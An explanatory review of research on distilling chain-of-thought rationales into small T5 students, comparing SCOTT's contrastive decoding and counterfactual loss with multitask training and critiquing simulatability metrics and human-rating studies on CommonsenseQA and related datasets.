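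Here $q$ is the question, and every probability also depends on the sample questions and on the rationale so far. Adding the two terms shows that the rule picks the token with the largest $P(t\mid q,a^*)^2 / P(t\mid q,a')$. Suppose "back" has probability 0.5 whichever answer is in the prompt, while "spine" has probability 0.3 if the answer is "no" and 0.05 if it is "yes". Greedy decoding picks "back". The contrastive rule picks "spine", which scores 1.8 against 0.5 for "back". The actual rationale, generated with a wrong answer as the substitute, was that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries.

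The technique comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which used it to improve open-ended writing such as stories and news. That paper compared a large model with a small one on the same prompt, because small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more often. SCOTT instead compares the teacher's predictions under two different prompts. This requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, so Wang and colleagues chose a model with public weights. It also requires an extra pass through the teacher for every token.

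Li and colleagues found that choosing tokens by the ratio alone can favour absurd ones. In one example, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's probability was so much lower that "NetMessage" had a higher ratio than the sensible continuation, "1961". They therefore consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. SCOTT has no such cut-off, but the extra $\log P$ in its rule has a similar effect: "NetMessage" would score about 0.0001 before taking logs. Some copies of the SCOTT paper print that term without the logarithm, which can't be what was intended. The rule would then choose "NetMessage", because its $G$ is over 10 and a plain probability never exceeds 1.

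Three annotators judged 100 of the teacher's rationales for StrategyQA, the dataset of yes/no questions that includes the strawberry question. The table shows the share of rationales that passed each check.

| Teacher's decoding | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive, empty answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

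Contrastive decoding clearly helps, but more than a third of the best rationales still don't support their answer. The annotators also agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For a question about whether a dozen pickles would ease hypertension, they preferred a rationale about sodium to the greedy one, which was about calories. But the preferred rationale gave the pickles' sodium content as about 0.5 g, against a recommended daily intake of 2.4 g, which is a poor argument for "no".

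Wang and colleagues collected no ratings of the wrong-answer rationales, which are the ones that matter most for the counterfactual part of the training.

### The two losses and their tags

The students are copies of T5, a language model whose encoder reads the input and whose decoder writes the output. The main ones have 3 billion parameters. Each student reads the question and writes the rationale followed by the answer. The *factual loss* is the ordinary loss on that output, summed over every token of the teacher's rationale $r$ and the correct answer:

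$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{factual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in (r,\,a^*)} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

The teacher then writes another rationale, $r'$, with a wrong answer in the prompt as though it were correct. On yes/no and true/false questions, the wrong answer is simply the other one. On multiple-choice questions, it is a random incorrect option. The training program feeds $r'$ to the student's decoder as if the student had written it, and the *counterfactual loss* applies to the answer that follows:

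$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

Training minimises the sum of the two. The student never practises writing a wrong-answer rationale. It only practises answering after one.

One example asks whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. In the factual version, the student learns to write that the wildcat does not prey on the jackrabbit and that the answer is no. In the counterfactual version, the student's decoder receives a rationale in which the wildcat is a predator and a threat, and the student learns to answer yes.

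SCOTT trains the student on contradictory answers to the same question, so it labels the two tasks with the keywords [Factual] and [Counterfactual]. The keyword appears at the start of the question and again at the start of the student's output. These tags change what the counterfactual loss can achieve.

### How a student could still ignore the rationale

On a yes/no question without tags, a student that ignores the rationale gives the same probabilities whether the rationale supports the correct answer or the wrong one: $p$ for the correct answer and $1-p$ for the other. Its total loss on the two answers is $-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A student that follows the rationale can bring the loss to zero. Leaving out the tags therefore has the effect its designers want, because even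 a student that has memorised the training questions has to use the rationale to get below 1.39 nats.

With five options and a wrong answer drawn at random each time, ignoring the rationale raises the loss even more. A student that ignores it minimizes its loss by putting half its probability on the correct answer and an eighth on each of the others, which gives $\ln 2 + \ln 8 \approx 2.77$.

Once the tags are added, a student on a yes/no question can give its usual answer after [Factual] and the opposite answer after [Counterfactual]. If it has learned the training answers, this brings its loss to zero without using the rationales. The shortcut works less well with five options, because the [Counterfactual] tag rules out the usual answer but doesn't identify which of the other four to give. Guessing uniformly among those four gives a loss of $\ln 4$.

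The student can also get around the loss, with any number of options, by following the rationale after [Counterfactual] and ignoring it after [Factual]. Both parts of its loss can then reach zero, but people would presumably use the student with the [Factual] tag, where it ignores its rationale. The table shows the lowest loss on the two answers for each kind of student, assuming that the student knows the correct answers to the training questions and that each wrong answer is drawn afresh at random.

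| Student | Two options, no tags | Five options, no tags | Two options, tags | Five options, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores the rationale | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Ignores it only after [Factual] | not possible | not possible | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the teacher writes only one wrong-answer rationale per question and training repeats it many times, a large student might also memorise which wrong option goes with which question. The penalty in the five-option columns would then shrink.

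A zero in the table means that the loss permits a behaviour, not that training will produce it. Many of the teacher's rationales end by stating the answer ("Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries"), and copying a stated conclusion may well be easier to learn than working out an answer and flipping it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether students use these loopholes.

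### Simulatability and accuracy on four datasets

Wang and colleagues trained and tested students on CommonsenseQA (five options), StrategyQA (yes/no), CREAK (true/false claims about people, places and other entities) and QASC (eight options, which requires combining facts). They ran each experiment with five random seeds and reported the averages.

Their measure of faithfulness is a simulatability score. They train a second model, the simulator, to predict the student's answer $\hat a$, sometimes from the question alone and sometimes with the student's rationale as well. The score, as printed, is the difference in accuracy:

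$$\text{Acc}(q, r \to \hat a) - \text{Acc}(q \to \hat a)$$

If the simulator predicts 60% of the student's answers from the questions alone and 75% when it is also given the rationales, the score is 15. The table shows the students' scores after training on the factual loss alone (before the arrow) and on both losses (after the arrow).

| Source of training rationales | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
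|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 8.7 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 43.8 |
| Greedy | 10.6 → 15.2 | 19.4 → 25.6 | 16.2 → 16.0 | 41.4 → 39.9 |
| Contrastive, empty answer | 13.2 → 17.7 | 22.4 → 28.5 | 17.3 → 18.4 | 42.6 → 46.6 |
| Contrastive, wrong answer | 16.0 → 17.9 | 20.8 → 29.4 | 17.5 → 21.9 | 42.7 → 45.3 |

Adding the counterfactual loss raised the score in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average gain across all twelve was 3.5 points. In both exceptions, the student had learned from greedy rationales. The loss seems to work better when the teacher's rationales are more closely tied to its answers, presumably because a student can't learn to follow a rationale that doesn't lead to the answer.

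The counterfactual loss changed accuracy little, by between −1.7 and +0.9 points, with an average of −0.3. Wang and colleagues describe all the distilled students as comparable, which is fair for most of them but less so on QASC, where the student trained on human rationales scored 68.6% and the full method (wrong-answer contrast and both losses) scored 63.5%. That first student was the most accurate on all four datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, arguing that a student with inconsistent rationales learns to answer independently of them. This explanation fits CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, where the student trained on human rationales had the lowest simulatability score, but not QASC, where it scored 43.8, higher than every other student without the counterfactual loss.

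The students also answered much more accurately than their teacher. When GPT-NeoX wrote its own rationales and answers, it scored 38.4% on CommonsenseQA and 32.6% on QASC. The students scored about 75% on CommonsenseQA. The correct answers in training came from the datasets, so the teacher contributed only the rationales. This differs from distillation that transfers a teacher's ability to a student. Agreement with this teacher would have had little value, and Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

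They also compared students of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger students were more accurate and had lower simulatability scores, which the paper explains by saying they have enough knowledge to answer without the rationale. But the score has a ceiling that could produce some of this pattern by itself. If a simulator can guess 80% of a student's answers from the questions alone, a rationale can add at most 20 points, and a more accurate student's answers may be easier to guess. The ceiling also makes scores hard to compare between datasets. QASC, for example, has eight options, which leaves more room for a rationale to help.

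### Damaging the rationale and supplying a better one

Two further tests measure how changing the rationale affects the student's answer. In the damage test, the experimenters replace half the tokens of the student's own rationale with random ones, feed the result back to the decoder and let the student answer. In the refinement test, they feed the decoder a rationale that the teacher wrote knowing the correct answer. For the student that learned from people, a human annotator wrote this rationale, also knowing the answer. Both tests use CommonsenseQA and CREAK.

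Wang and colleagues report changes in accuracy. The table shows each student's final accuracy in per cent, which is its ordinary accuracy plus the reported change.

| Training rationales and losses | CommonsenseQA: own rationale | Damaged | Supplied | CREAK: own rationale | Damaged | Supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, factual | 75.7 | 74.6 | 98.5 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 93.2 |
| Greedy, factual | 75.2 | 62.9 | 98.9 | 79.9 | 72.2 | 95.1 |
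| Greedy, both | 75.0 | 20.6 | 98.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 | 94.6 |
| Empty, factual | 74.9 | 46.9 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 97.1 |
| Empty, both | 74.9 | 17.0 | 99.4 | 79.3 | 62.6 | 97.2 |
| Wrong, factual | 75.3 | 54.0 | 99.5 | 80.2 | 70.3 | 98.8 |
| Wrong, both | 75.4 | 14.4 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 98.6 |

The damage test on CommonsenseQA gives the strongest evidence for the counterfactual loss. Accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points for students trained on the teacher's rationales without this loss. For students trained with it, accuracy fell by 54 to 61 points, to or below the 20% expected from guessing. The rationales in this test were the students' own, so the habit of following a rationale must have carried over from the counterfactual task to the ordinary one, which the training losses did not guarantee.

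The refinement test is much less informative. Wang and colleagues conclude that counterfactual training makes a student easier to correct, because its accuracy rises more when it gets a better rationale. But on CommonsenseQA every student ends up between 98.5% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for differences. On CREAK, for students that learned from wrong-answer contrast, the counterfactual loss raises the gain from 18.6 to 20.1 points, but only because the student trained with it starts 1.7 points lower. Final accuracy is 98.6% with the loss and 98.8% without it.

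The student that learned from human rationales shows that the two tests measure different things. Damaging its rationale lowers its CommonsenseQA score by only 1.1 points, which the paper interprets as a sign that it largely ignores what it writes. But giving the same student a rationale raises its score from 75.7% to 98.5%, which could not happen if it ignored rationales. Perhaps its own rationales contain little worth following. Or perhaps it uses a clear rationale and falls back on the question when the text is garbled, which is hardly a fault in a system people rely on. A student whose score drops to 14.4% when its rationale is turned into noise depends heavily on that rationale, but is also brittle.

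CREAK is the dataset where a student could use the tags to avoid reading, and the counterfactual loss has a smaller effect there than on CommonsenseQA. Damage lowered scores by 11 to 17 points for students with the loss and by 6 to 10 points for those without it (leaving out the student that learned from people). Raw points exaggerate the difference between the datasets, because a student on CREAK, a true/false dataset, can fall only about 30 points before it is guessing. Among students that learned from wrong-answer contrast, damage on CREAK removed 61% of the advantage over guessing with the counterfactual loss and 33% without it. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 100% and 39%.

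So the students on CREAK did not simply learn to flip their answers, since damaging the rationale would not hurt a student that never read it. They may still have flipped their answers on some questions. Another explanation is that half a rationale is often enough to settle a true/false question. If the remaining half includes "is not a predator", the student can still reach the same verdict, whereas on CommonsenseQA it needs the words that pick out one option among five.

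StrategyQA also has two answers, and the counterfactual loss increased simulatability most there, by 6 to 9 points. One possible reason is that a student can't reliably flip the correct answer unless it can work that answer out from the question. If it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.6 from the question alone, ignoring the rationale results in a loss of $-2\ln 0.6 \approx 1.02$ nats over the two versions, even with tags. At 0.8 the loss is 0.45 nats. Students scored about 61% on StrategyQA and 79% on CREAK, so the rationale was probably more useful to them on StrategyQA, at least until they had memorised the training answers. This is speculative, and two datasets can't establish it. Wang and colleagues did not train a student without tags, or put a wrong-answer rationale after the [Factual] tag to see whether the answer followed it. Either experiment would be easy to run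 and would test the loophole directly.

### What raises a simulatability score

The SCOTT paper calls its score LAS and cites Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, but the formula it prints leaves out the adjustment. The problem that the adjustment addresses is that a rationale can help a simulator just by stating the answer. Hase and colleagues therefore check whether the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone. If it can, the rationale counts as leaking. They then compute the difference in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales and average the two, giving each group equal weight:

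$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak, and these raise the simulator's accuracy by 40 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The plain difference is $0.9 \times 40 - 0.1 \times 10 = 35$, while LAS is $(40 - 10)/2 = 15$. The choice of formula would matter a lot in practice too, because Hase and colleagues estimated that human rationales leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on natural language inference. They don't regard a leak as a defect, since a good rationale often makes its conclusion obvious, but they want to know what the rest of the rationale contributes.

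*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) computes the plain difference, accuracy with the rationale minus accuracy without it, against the dataset's correct answers. Wang and colleagues apply this version to the teacher. Because the target is the correct answer, a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer lowers the score. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), rationales from models that had not seen the answers cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 57.0% to about 44%, a score of around −13.

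In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) tested rationales that only turn the question and answer into a sentence, such as "Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. Both LAS and the plain difference gave these rationales high scores, even though they explain nothing. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the problem on StrategyQA, using the correct answer as the target. The last column shows their own measure.

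| Rationale | Plain difference | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts from the dataset | 0.138 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.119 |
| Question and answer as a sentence | 0.376 | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.038 |

The plain difference scores the words "The answer is True" three times as high as the facts that show why. The adjusted score does not fix this. It is undefined when every rationale leaks the answer, because one of its two groups is then empty, and it ranks a restatement of the answer above the real facts. On CommonsenseQA, where it is defined, it gives the bare answer 0.506 and proper human rationales only 0.365. Printing the original formula would therefore not have corrected SCOTT's measurements.

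RORA avoids this problem by applying a form of counterfactual training to the evaluator. A small model that sees only rationales identifies the words that reveal the answer, and a second model replaces those words with ones that fit each possible answer. The evaluator then trains on all the versions with the invariance penalty that Fan and colleagues used on edited examples, so it learns to ignore words that change with the stated answer. As the table shows, adding the answer to a set of facts barely changes the RORA score. The score correlates moderately with human ratings of individual rationales (0.36).

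These results cast doubt on some of the teacher scores in SCOTT. On StrategyQA, Wang and colleagues report 15.2 for human rationales, close to the 13.8 points that Jiang and colleagues found for the dataset's facts. Greedy decoding gets 26.0, and contrastive decoding gets 29.9 when the contrasting answer is empty and 33.0 when it is wrong. Yet the annotators judged that fewer than half of the greedy rationales supported their answer. Unlike a list of facts, the teacher's rationales usually state their conclusion. Of the fifteen that the SCOTT paper prints for StrategyQA, twelve give the answer outright. A simulator would easily predict "no" from the one whose conclusion is that Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, even though its premises are that Harris is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god.

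The advantage of contrastive over greedy decoding is more credible, because both kinds of rationale tend to state the answer. The annotators, who were asked whether the rationales supported the answer and gave new information, also ranked the three kinds of decoding in the same order as their scores.

Leakage is a smaller problem for the students than it first seems, because students with and without the counterfactual loss learned to write rationales from the same factual examples. There is no obvious reason why one group would state its conclusions much more often. If the score still rises, the likely reason is that the student's answer agrees more often with the conclusion it has just written. That is a real improvement in consistency, which an unfaithful student can lack. But we can't tell from the score whether the answer depends on the reasons or only on the final sentence, or whether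 the student chose the answer before writing the rationale. A student that chooses an answer from the question and then writes a rationale to fit it would be easy to simulate, so the damage test is better evidence of dependence. *FRAME* (2022) similarly argues that a rationale with the highest possible score need not explain all of a model's reasoning.

The simulator is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Hase and his co-authors did the simulator's job on 600 examples. Their judgements of which rationales leaked the answer correlated at 0.53 with the simulator's, but their scores for individual rationales correlated at only 0.29. Crowdworkers' ratings of rationales did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale leaked the answer.

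### Following a rationale and reasoning well

A model that follows its written reasoning exactly will also follow any mistakes in it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* illustrates a test of this with the question of what 5! equals. The correct rationale multiplies the numbers from 1 to 5 and gets 120. The experimenters change the product to 100, and the model answers 100. This answer is wrong, but it is the desired result for faithfulness because it depends on the written reasoning. A model that corrected the error and answered 120 would look less faithful.

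The counterfactual loss trains the student to follow a rationale even when it is wrong. In the jackrabbit example, the student is rewarded for treating the wildcat as a predator of the jackrabbit, and would be penalised for using prior knowledge to contradict the rationale. The loss doesn't train the student to tell good rationales from bad ones, or to write rationales at all. Since any gain in accuracy would have to come from writing better rationales, one would expect the flat accuracy figures.

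It can be useful for a student to follow its rationale even when the rationale is wrong, because a person who finds the error has probably found the cause of the wrong answer, and correcting the rationale should correct the answer. Wang and colleagues present their method in these terms and say that they aimed at faithfulness rather than performance. But following a rationale doesn't show that a student has learned concepts. A student that had learned why back pain spoils strawberry picking should be able to apply the idea to raspberries, or to moving house, and should resist a rationale that gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues tested SCOTT's students on questions from the same datasets used in training, and the annotators saw only the teacher's rationales, so the results leave open whether the training helps on new data and how good the students' own rationales are.

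## Counterfactual and multitask training compared on CommonsenseQA

SCOTT's students all write a rationale before answering. Multitask training separates the two tasks, so a student can answer without writing a rationale. Hendriks, Spitzer and their co-authors compared counterfactual training with multitask training, using the same teacher, students and dataset for both. Multitask training gave much higher accuracy, although the comparison changed more than one variable.

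### Answering and explaining as separate tasks

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, introduced the multitask method that later papers use as a baseline. They wanted students to learn from a teacher's rationales without needing the teacher afterwards. If a student takes a rationale as part of its input, someone has to run the teacher on every new question, which defeats the purpose of distillation. They made the rationale a second output instead. After the tag [label], the student learns to give the answer, and after the tag [rationale], it learns to write the teacher's rationale. The loss is

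$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

Both terms are cross-entropy losses averaged over the training questions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the rationales. After training, the user supplies the [label] tag and the student answers immediately.

In multitask training, a student given the CommonsenseQA question about what a driver needs even to begin is trained to write "sight" when the input has the [label] tag. With the [rationale] tag, it might be trained to write that a person who can't see the road can't drive on it. The same parameters produce both outputs, so learning to write rationales is meant to improve the answers. But the loss doesn't require the two outputs to agree, so a student could answer "keys" and still write a good rationale for "sight".

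Hsieh and colleagues used PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, as their main teacher. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a T5 student with 220 million parameters. The first two datasets cover natural language inference, and SVAMP covers school maths.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale and answer in one output | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
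| Multitask | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Multitask training helped on all four datasets, but on CommonsenseQA it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points over training on answers alone. Writing the rationale before the answer, as SCOTT's students do, lowered accuracy there by 0.8 points. The student reached 63.25% with rationales from GPT-NeoX, SCOTT's much smaller teacher, almost the same as with PaLM's. Rationales from either teacher therefore made little difference to the accuracy of a student this small on CommonsenseQA.

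Even where rationales help, the student may not be learning to reason. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on rationales from Mistral-7B and varied the position of the rationale. When the rationale comes after the answer, the student answers without first generating a rationale, much as in multitask training. They also shuffled the words of each rationale. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA.

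| What the student learns to write | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Shuffling the words in each rationale severely hurts accuracy when the student has to produce the rationale before it answers. When the shuffled rationale comes after the answer, the student keeps between 63% and 92% of the gain over training on answers alone, depending on the model. Shuffling removes the steps of the argument, but the student can still learn which words go with a question and its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues trained students on only the few words in each rationale that most influenced a model's answer, and got accuracies slightly above those from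 full rationales (71.3%, 74.8% and 73.9%).

Rationales gave the student more than extra room to compute. Putting a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the answer helped GPT-2 a little, up to about 11 tokens, but never as much as rationales did.

The words in a rationale may still teach the student something true. One question in the study asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would throw a baseball faster, and the rationale includes "strength", which is the real reason, so a student could learn to connect strength with throwing. But the student's higher accuracy is not evidence that it works through a rationale to reach an answer, and neither multitask training nor the answer-first format requires it to.

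### Three losses and four students

Hendriks and colleagues used LLaMA-2-13B as the teacher and two sizes of T5 as students, with 220 and 770 million parameters. CommonsenseQA supplied 9,741 training questions and 1,221 test questions. In the notation used above for SCOTT, with $r$ and $a^*$ for the rationale and the correct answer, $r'$ and $a'$ for the wrong-answer rationale and the wrong answer, $f$ for the student and $\ell$ for cross-entropy, the losses for one question are

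$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{multitask}} &= \ell(f(q), a^*) + \ell(f(q), r)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} &= \ell(f(q), a^*) + \ell(f(q, r'), a')\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}} &= \mathcal{L}_{\text{multitask}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Training averages each loss over all the questions. In multitask training, a tag in the prompt indicates whether the student should answer or explain.

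The counterfactual loss as printed doesn't match its description. According to the text, the student learns to answer *and explain* correctly when given only the question, but the first term of the loss contains only the answer. The text is more likely to be right, because people later rated this student's rationales at about 4 out of 5, and a student never trained to write rationales could hardly have scored that high. Presumably the first term covers a rationale and an answer in one output, as SCOTT's factual loss does.

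Another difference from SCOTT could matter more. Wang and colleagues put the wrong-answer rationale where the student's own would normally go, but the formula here includes it in the input with the question. A student could learn to follow rationales it reads and still ignore those it writes. In the study's raw data, released as *Knowledge Distillation Method Comparison*, Hendriks (2025) also labels the counterfactual method "counterfactual-prefix", which suggests a tag like SCOTT's, with the same loophole.

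The study's own addition is critique-revision prompting, a way of improving the teacher's rationales before any student sees them. It has three steps:

1. The teacher gets the question and the correct answer and writes a rationale.
2. It gets all of that back with an instruction to criticise the rationale.
3. It gets everything again, including the criticism, and rewrites the rationale.

For the driving question, the first rationale might say only that drivers need to see. The criticism might be that this doesn't rule out "keys", and the revision might add that keys are no use to someone who can't see where the car is going. The idea of critique and revision comes from Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own responses to make them less harmful. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Efficient and Robust Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that critique and revision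 take a lot of computation when a model has to do them for every answer it gives. In distillation, the teacher does them once per training question, and the student needs no extra computation when it answers.

The teacher was not a very good critic and often exaggerated the faults, and the revised rationales were longer. However, a preliminary check found that revision added relevant information and better distinguished the correct answer from the others.

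Hendriks and colleagues compared four students. Three learned from the original rationales, one each by multitask, counterfactual and combined training. The fourth had combined training on revised rationales. They limited the comparison to four because people would have to rate each student's output, and chose these because they looked most promising in preliminary experiments. They left out three students that would have made the results much easier to interpret: one trained on answers alone, one that writes a rationale and an answer without the counterfactual task, and one with multitask training on revised rationales.

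### Accuracy

The table shows each student's results relative to the student with counterfactual training. The first two columns show differences in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over training runs with different random seeds. The last column shows the difference in quality, rated on a five-point scale in the human study described below.

| Training | Accuracy, 220M | Accuracy, 770M | Rated quality |
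|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multitask | +12.66 | +6.24 | +0.138 |
| Combined | +7.93 | +6.54 | +0.109 |
| Combined, revised rationales | +10.25 | +4.34 | +0.284 |

The differences of 12.66 and 6.24 points correspond to about 155 and 76 of the 1,221 questions, far too many to be due to chance. Adding counterfactual training to multitask training lowered the small student's accuracy by 4.73 points and raised the large student's by 0.30 points, or about four questions, which is not a significant change.

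Hendriks and colleagues say that their students do about as well as students that learned from PaLM. If their small multitask student scored close to the 63% that Hsieh and colleagues report, the counterfactual one scored about 50%. Hsieh and colleagues got 62% by training on answers alone. Results from different papers aren't exactly comparable, but a 12-point gap is hard to explain that way, and it suggests that this version of counterfactual training made the small student considerably less accurate.

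Hendriks and colleagues suggest that practising wrong answers confuses a student. This may contribute, but SCOTT's results count against it as the main cause, since Wang and colleagues report that T5 students of the same two sizes had comparable accuracy with and without the counterfactual loss. Contradictory labels also don't by themselves make a student choose the wrong option, because with five options, as calculated above, the correct answer still gets the most probability even if the student ignores the rationale.

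The output format may also contribute to the accuracy loss. If the counterfactual student writes a rationale before its answer, a confused rationale can lead to a wrong answer. The multitask student answers directly, so it doesn't have this problem. The combined student is also trained to answer directly, which could be why it recovers most of the lost accuracy at the small size and all of it at the large size. Hsieh and colleagues found a difference of only 1.9 points on CommonsenseQA between multitask training and a single output with both rationale and answer, so format would have to matter much more here to explain the whole loss. Training a student to write a rationale and answer without the counterfactual task would show how much of the 12.66-point loss comes from counterfactual training.

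The comparison between the two model sizes is also unreliable. Hendriks and colleagues found no significant interaction between training method and model size (p = 0.804) and conclude that the methods' effects don't depend on size. This conclusion fits poorly with the multitask advantage, which was twice as large in the small student as in the large one. It also weakens their remarks about revision, which changed accuracy by +2.32 points in the small student (not significant) and −2.20 in the large one (significant). They suggest that long rationales overwhelm small models but not large ones, yet that would predict the opposite pattern.

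They also conclude that a small teacher is enough, since LLaMA-2-13B produced students about as accurate as PaLM's. This is probably true for CommonsenseQA, and the GPT-NeoX result is consistent with it. But CommonsenseQA is a weak test of teachers because the rationales added so little there. Hsieh and colleagues found that PaLM's rationales beat GPT-NeoX's by 1.4 points on ANLI and 2.5 on SVAMP.

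### Ratings from 117 people

For the second half of the study, Hendriks and colleagues asked people to judge the students' rationales. They recruited 120 participants online, most of them in the United Kingdom, and dropped three who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 117 read 12 rationales, three from each student, and rated every one from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- plausibility: the rationale is sound and reasonable
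- understandability: its wording is clear and unambiguous
- completeness: it has the relevant information at the right level of detail
- satisfaction: the reader feels able to understand the system well enough
- contrastiveness: it says why the student chose this answer and not another

This gives 7,020 ratings. Participants saw only rationales for questions that the student had answered correctly, so that a wrong answer would not lower the rationale's rating.

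The students differed significantly on only two of the five qualities, completeness and contrastiveness. The student given combined training on revised rationales was rated highest on both. Its lead was significant over all three other students on contrastiveness, but only over the counterfactual student on completeness. These effects were small. A randomly drawn rating for this student would be higher than one for the counterfactual student about 60% of the time on contrastiveness and 58% on completeness, counting ties as half.

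Hendriks and colleagues then averaged the five qualities into a single score and ran a regression with the counterfactual student as the baseline, which already scored 4.04 out of 5. Multitask training added 0.138 and combined training added 0.109, though the second figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. With revised rationales, combined training added 0.284. Rationale length made no difference, so the revised rationales were not rated higher simply for being longer. Adjusting for participants' age, sex, country, education and employment hardly changed the estimates. Some of those characteristics mattered more than the training, however. Participants in the United States gave ratings 0.54 lower than those in the United Kingdom, almost twice the largest difference between students.

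Revision accounts for 0.175 of the 0.284, more than half. Without revision, adding counterfactual to multitask training lowered the score by a negligible 0.029. Yet Hendriks and colleagues recommend using all three methods together when the quality of rationales is critical. Their results support using revision and choosing multitask over counterfactual training. The results don't justify adding the counterfactual task, because the researchers didn't test multitask training with revised rationales but without that task. A student trained that way might have had equally good rationales, and the small version might have been more accurate.

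### Rationales that read well and rationales that get used

Hendriks and colleagues say that their result contradicts SCOTT, but SCOTT's claim for the counterfactual loss was about faithfulness. None of the five qualities measures faithfulness, and a participant who sees one question and one rationale cannot judge it. Hendriks and colleagues read Wang and colleagues as arguing that counterfactual training makes rationales more factual, and say the two studies differ because theirs asked people and SCOTT relied on a language model. They are right that an automatic score is no substitute for human judgement and that simulatability scores have problems of their own.

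Two student models could both answer "sight" to the driving question for different reasons. The first picks it because of some quirk in the wording, then, when asked to explain, writes a clear paragraph about drivers, roads and eyes, and why keys come second. The second writes "Driver must see. So sight is first" and takes its answer from that rationale. People would rate the first student's explanation higher, but if someone changed the rationales to argue for keys, only the second student would change its answer. Counterfactual training could well produce students more like the second, and multitask training students more like the first, in which case both studies would be right.

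The multitask student can't pass such a test, because it answers without its rationale as input, so the rationale has no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues gave this as their reason for avoiding multitask training. A second model might still predict the answer quite well from the rationale, because both come from the same parameters, and what the student has learned about why sight matters may show in both. But correcting the rationale wouldn't correct the answer.

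The two studies also use different baselines. SCOTT compares students trained with and without the counterfactual loss, all of which write a rationale and then an answer. Hendriks and colleagues compare the counterfactual student with a multitask one, so their study would not have been a replication of SCOTT even if they had measured faithfulness.

Showing people only correctly answered questions makes the ratings cleaner, but it removes the wrong answers, where a faithful rationale is most useful. *RFEval (2026)*, a benchmark for faithful reasoning, has a separate category for models that follow their reasoning consistently to a wrong answer. It also has the reverse category, which includes "silent corrections", where the reasoning points to one answer and the model gives a different, correct one without comment. Hendriks and colleagues' rule keeps silent corrections but excludes every faithful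 mistake. Under this rule, the less accurate counterfactual student also contributed rationales from a smaller set of questions, probably easier ones, which may have inflated its ratings.

A rationale can also be factually wrong even if it reads well or determines the answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning (2026)* examined this in medicine by comparing the same student model's reasoning, step by step, before and after distillation on rationales. The student's answers improved, but its individual steps became less reliable. Within a single rationale, hedged steps were still a useful warning, but the student's hedging didn't track the overall drop in reliability. Participants in the CommonsenseQA study could check claims about everyday life against their own experience, but lay readers' plausibility ratings would be a poor guide to the accuracy of medical rationales.

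Ramesh and colleagues found that distillation made the reasoning of a student with half a billion parameters more similar to its teacher's on school maths problems (51.4%, compared with 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning), but did not necessarily preserve how the teacher reached its decisions. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses (2026)* argues more generally that a student's retained score should not count by default as evidence that distillation succeeded. Hendriks and colleagues compared multitask and counterfactual training by accuracy and by readers' impressions of the rationales. They didn't measure faithfulness or agreement with the teacher, or test whether any student relied less on shortcuts.

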